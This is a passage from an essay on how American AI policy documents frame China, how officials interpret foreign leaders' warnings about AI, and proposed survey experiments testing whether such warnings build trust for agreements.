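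| | National Security Commission on AI, 2019 | Biden's executive order, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The commission, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times. Threat-based documents came mostly from Trump's first term and risk-based ones from Biden's, but the researchers thought they had too few documents to attribute the difference to the presidents. The type of institution may explain it as well, since a defence commission focuses on adversaries under any president.

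The results depend on the researchers' judgement about which documents to include and what each passage means. They coded "control" 659 times, but the word could refer to arms control, export controls or human control of machines. Language can also be a poor guide to action. Biden's order, for example, reads like ordinary regulation but relied on emergency powers. The counts of UN speeches that mention AI show that leaders had begun to talk about it, but they don't show whether listeners believed them.

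Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also argue that threat-based language can sometimes make everyone safer. If Washington orders companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, the same protections make the models harder for terrorists to steal. Governments gave up biological weapons for national reasons before they negotiated a ban. This complicates Nathan Sears's view that appeals to national security defeat appeals to the security of humanity, since a government can reduce a shared danger while thinking only of its rival. The argument works best for theft and misuse, and is much weaker for loss of control if fear of the rival also makes the government speed up AI development.

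### How officials hear foreign warnings

The people whose reactions matter most are the officials who advise a president on whether a rival means what he says. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives some evidence of what American officials thought about the race itself. It quotes Axios reporters who spoke privately with Biden's senior officials and wrote that the officials had worried about ethics and jobs, but that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

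In public, Biden combined the two messages. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes his farewell address, in which he said that without safeguards AI could create new threats, and that "America — not China — must lead the world" in developing it. The private account is probably exaggerated, because Biden's reporting rule burdened American companies without slowing China. Officials talking to reporters may want to sound tough, and reporters like a blunt story. The account also does not show what these officials thought of Chinese warnings.

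Older research on other subjects is more helpful. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how British leaders judged Nazi Germany's intentions and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union's. She found that leaders relied on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies concentrated on military capabilities. If the same holds for AI, American analysts who count Chinese chips and data centres will conclude that China is racing, whatever Xi says in Shanghai, and Trump will trust his own impression of Xi.

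In 2018 Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon published an experiment in which members of Israel's parliament judged how determined a foreign leader was in an invented crisis. Costly signals, such as public threats and troop movements, made the leader seem more determined. How far the politicians believed these signals varied more with their general outlook on foreign policy than with their experience. The experiment concerned readiness to fight, and a leader who wants to signal restraint may find it harder to convince a hawk.

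*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that American talk of a race could push China into one, but it does not measure how Chinese officials have reacted to such talk. The best evidence would be the minutes of their meetings, but historians had to wait decades for the equivalent Soviet papers.

### The experiments that are missing

None of these studies tests whether a foreign leader's warning about AI makes people more willing to trust that country with an agreement. Such a study could follow Schweinberger (2022), which used parallel experiments in China and the United States to test how the changing balance of power affects support for economic cooperation. Surveys on sensitive subjects are also possible in China. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), the polling company Ipsos asked people in nine countries, including China and Taiwan, about military AI.

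An experiment on AI warnings could divide people in each country into four groups. One would read that the rival might win the race, another that AI might escape human control, a third both messages and a fourth neither. The fourth group, which would not read about a race, would fix the main weakness of the 2018 design. Researchers would then ask participants whether the rival would keep a promise to slow down, and whether their own country should accept inspections if the rival did too. They would need about 6,300 people in each country, or nearly 1,600 per group, to have a good chance of detecting a five-point shift in agreement. They should ask again some weeks later, since the effect of a single message often fades. Chinese participants might give the answers they thought were safe to give.

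A smaller study could put the same scenario to retired diplomats, intelligence analysts and defence officials. All of them would read that a rival was building data centres quickly. Some would also read that its leader had warned of losing control of AI, and others that he had given the same warning and offered to admit inspectors. Each official would estimate the probability that the rival would hold back if their own country did. In the game described earlier, a speech should hardly change that estimate, while an offer of inspections should raise it. If the speech alone raised it nearly as much, warnings would be more useful in diplomacy than the theory of cheap talk implies.
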